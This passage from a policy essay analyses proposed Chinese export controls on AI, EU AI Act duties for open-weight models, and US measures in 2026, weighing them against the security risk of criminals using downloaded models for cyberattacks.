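The effect on publication depends on how an automatic licence would work. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, exports could proceed upon registration. Colville notes that no procedure exists yet for technology, and that automatic import licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects open release to continue much as before, but the ministries would have a way to delay or block it. A wait of ten working days would give defenders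 almost no time to install fixes.

The exemption for technology that is already public also gives developers a reason to publish before the final list takes effect. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the proposal doesn't by itself require anyone abroad to stop using copies they already have.

One requirement in Announcement 48 applied immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of any listed technology beforehand, including those already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list with such an interim system. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be an attempt to cover open-source publication.

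The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, still described the changes to the list as a proposal. Registration was in force, but by that account the bans and licence requirements were not yet.

Some companies changed their releases without waiting for the government's proposal to take effect. Ding and Anderson report that after the proposal, Tencent weakened Hy4, Alibaba decided to withhold Qwen's weights and Moonshot filtered data, but they don't quote Tencent or Alibaba saying the proposal was the reason.

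The draft rules explain Tencent's choice better than Alibaba's. A model with weaker attack skills is less likely to fall under the proposed ban, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has warned that models' cyber abilities will become strong enough to cause real harm. Alibaba could probably have published under an automatic licence, and keeping the weights also lets it charge for access to the full model, so its decision is weak evidence that the rules have changed behaviour.

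### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models directly. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Chinese one.

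The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. The code of practice that helps providers comply lists offensive hacking as one of the risks to assess. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

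These duties allow publication but require a provider to be able to justify it beforehand, which is the right time because nobody can reverse the decision. The Act also lets the Commission demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is useful against a hosted service but can't remove copies from people's machines. The drafters partly recognised this when they wrote in the preamble that compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release.

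The rules also leave a gap for people who modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less. A criminal gang would ignore the duties anyway, but the threshold also exempts hobbyists who remove the refusals and post the altered model online.

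### The United States

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The report is now mostly of historical interest, because no model at the time could complete an attack like the one in "The Last Ones".

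In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of advanced models. The rule exempted weights that were already public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries facing the restrictions an incentive to turn to open-source models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, applied to hosted models. It was legally a licence requirement, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. Gold (2026),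 in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the partner that found the jailbreak.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Export law also normally treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the foreigner receives the technology itself, and a Fable user receives answers but not the weights. The rules also exempt widely disseminated software. That exception would presumably fit published weights better than a hosted model, so American law was weakest against open release, the form of access that is hardest to reverse.

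The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with officials on the risks. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls. Foreign competitors had already used the episode in their advertising. According to Lawfare, Japan's Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls".

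In July, U.S. officials considered procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings for Chinese open models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The article adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its trade blacklist the year before. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models.

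In August the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme therefore left out models that an attacker can easily download.

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that by mid-November the government had still not restricted Chinese AI companies, but was considering a milder rule that would require firms such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. A joint report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) then recommended building American alternatives, tracking which models are in use, and sharing threat information. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November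 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the Democrats' AI policy is still unclear.

None of these measures limits what an American developer may publish. Under the most forceful recent rule, in effect since 19 November, the Commerce Department controls certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. Guidance issued on 1 December requires some operators to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

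### Security reasons and other reasons

Governments usually defend these rules on security grounds, but many supporters also have commercial or geopolitical aims. A rough way to separate the security case for a rule from these other aims is to consider how the rule would affect an extortion gang.

China's ban on AI attack tools has a clear security reason, since the commerce ministry fears that criminals or other non-state groups could use them against critical infrastructure. The licence requirement for large models is harder to explain on security grounds. The draft would almost automatically allow publication of these models, which a gang could then download, but would impose more conditions on running one in the data centre of a foreign partner, a known company that both governments can supervise.

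ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model controls as mainly about intellectual property and the cyber controls as mainly about state security. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a business adviser who sees the controls on AI, solar and biotechnology as a signal from Beijing about industries where China has a growing edge. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, refers to protecting the country's economic and technological interests.

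American concern about Chinese models is similarly mixed. Only one of the House report's five findings is mainly about risks in the models themselves. The others concern the models' wide use by firms, their low price, the copying of American models, and Beijing's wish to make other countries dependent. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes the commercial strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about security and thinks the larger danger is that American developers can't compete with models that cost up to 30 times less per token.

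A government can reasonably worry about dependence, but discouraging Airbnb from using a Chinese model wouldn't protect a clinic from ransom demands, because the gang would still have its copy. In the first case above, such a rule would reduce the further benefit of 100 and leave the harm of 300 unchanged. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

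The computing rule is also partly a commercial weapon, but it could affect the gang. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Attackers who wait for the next open model would wait longer. In the earlier table on head starts, raising attackers' average wait from 5.5 months to 12 increased defenders' chance of success within a six-month window from 48% to 59%. The gain would be smaller if other Chinese developers kept publishing models using domestic chips. Defenders who run open models themselves, as Hugging Face did in July, would also wait longer.
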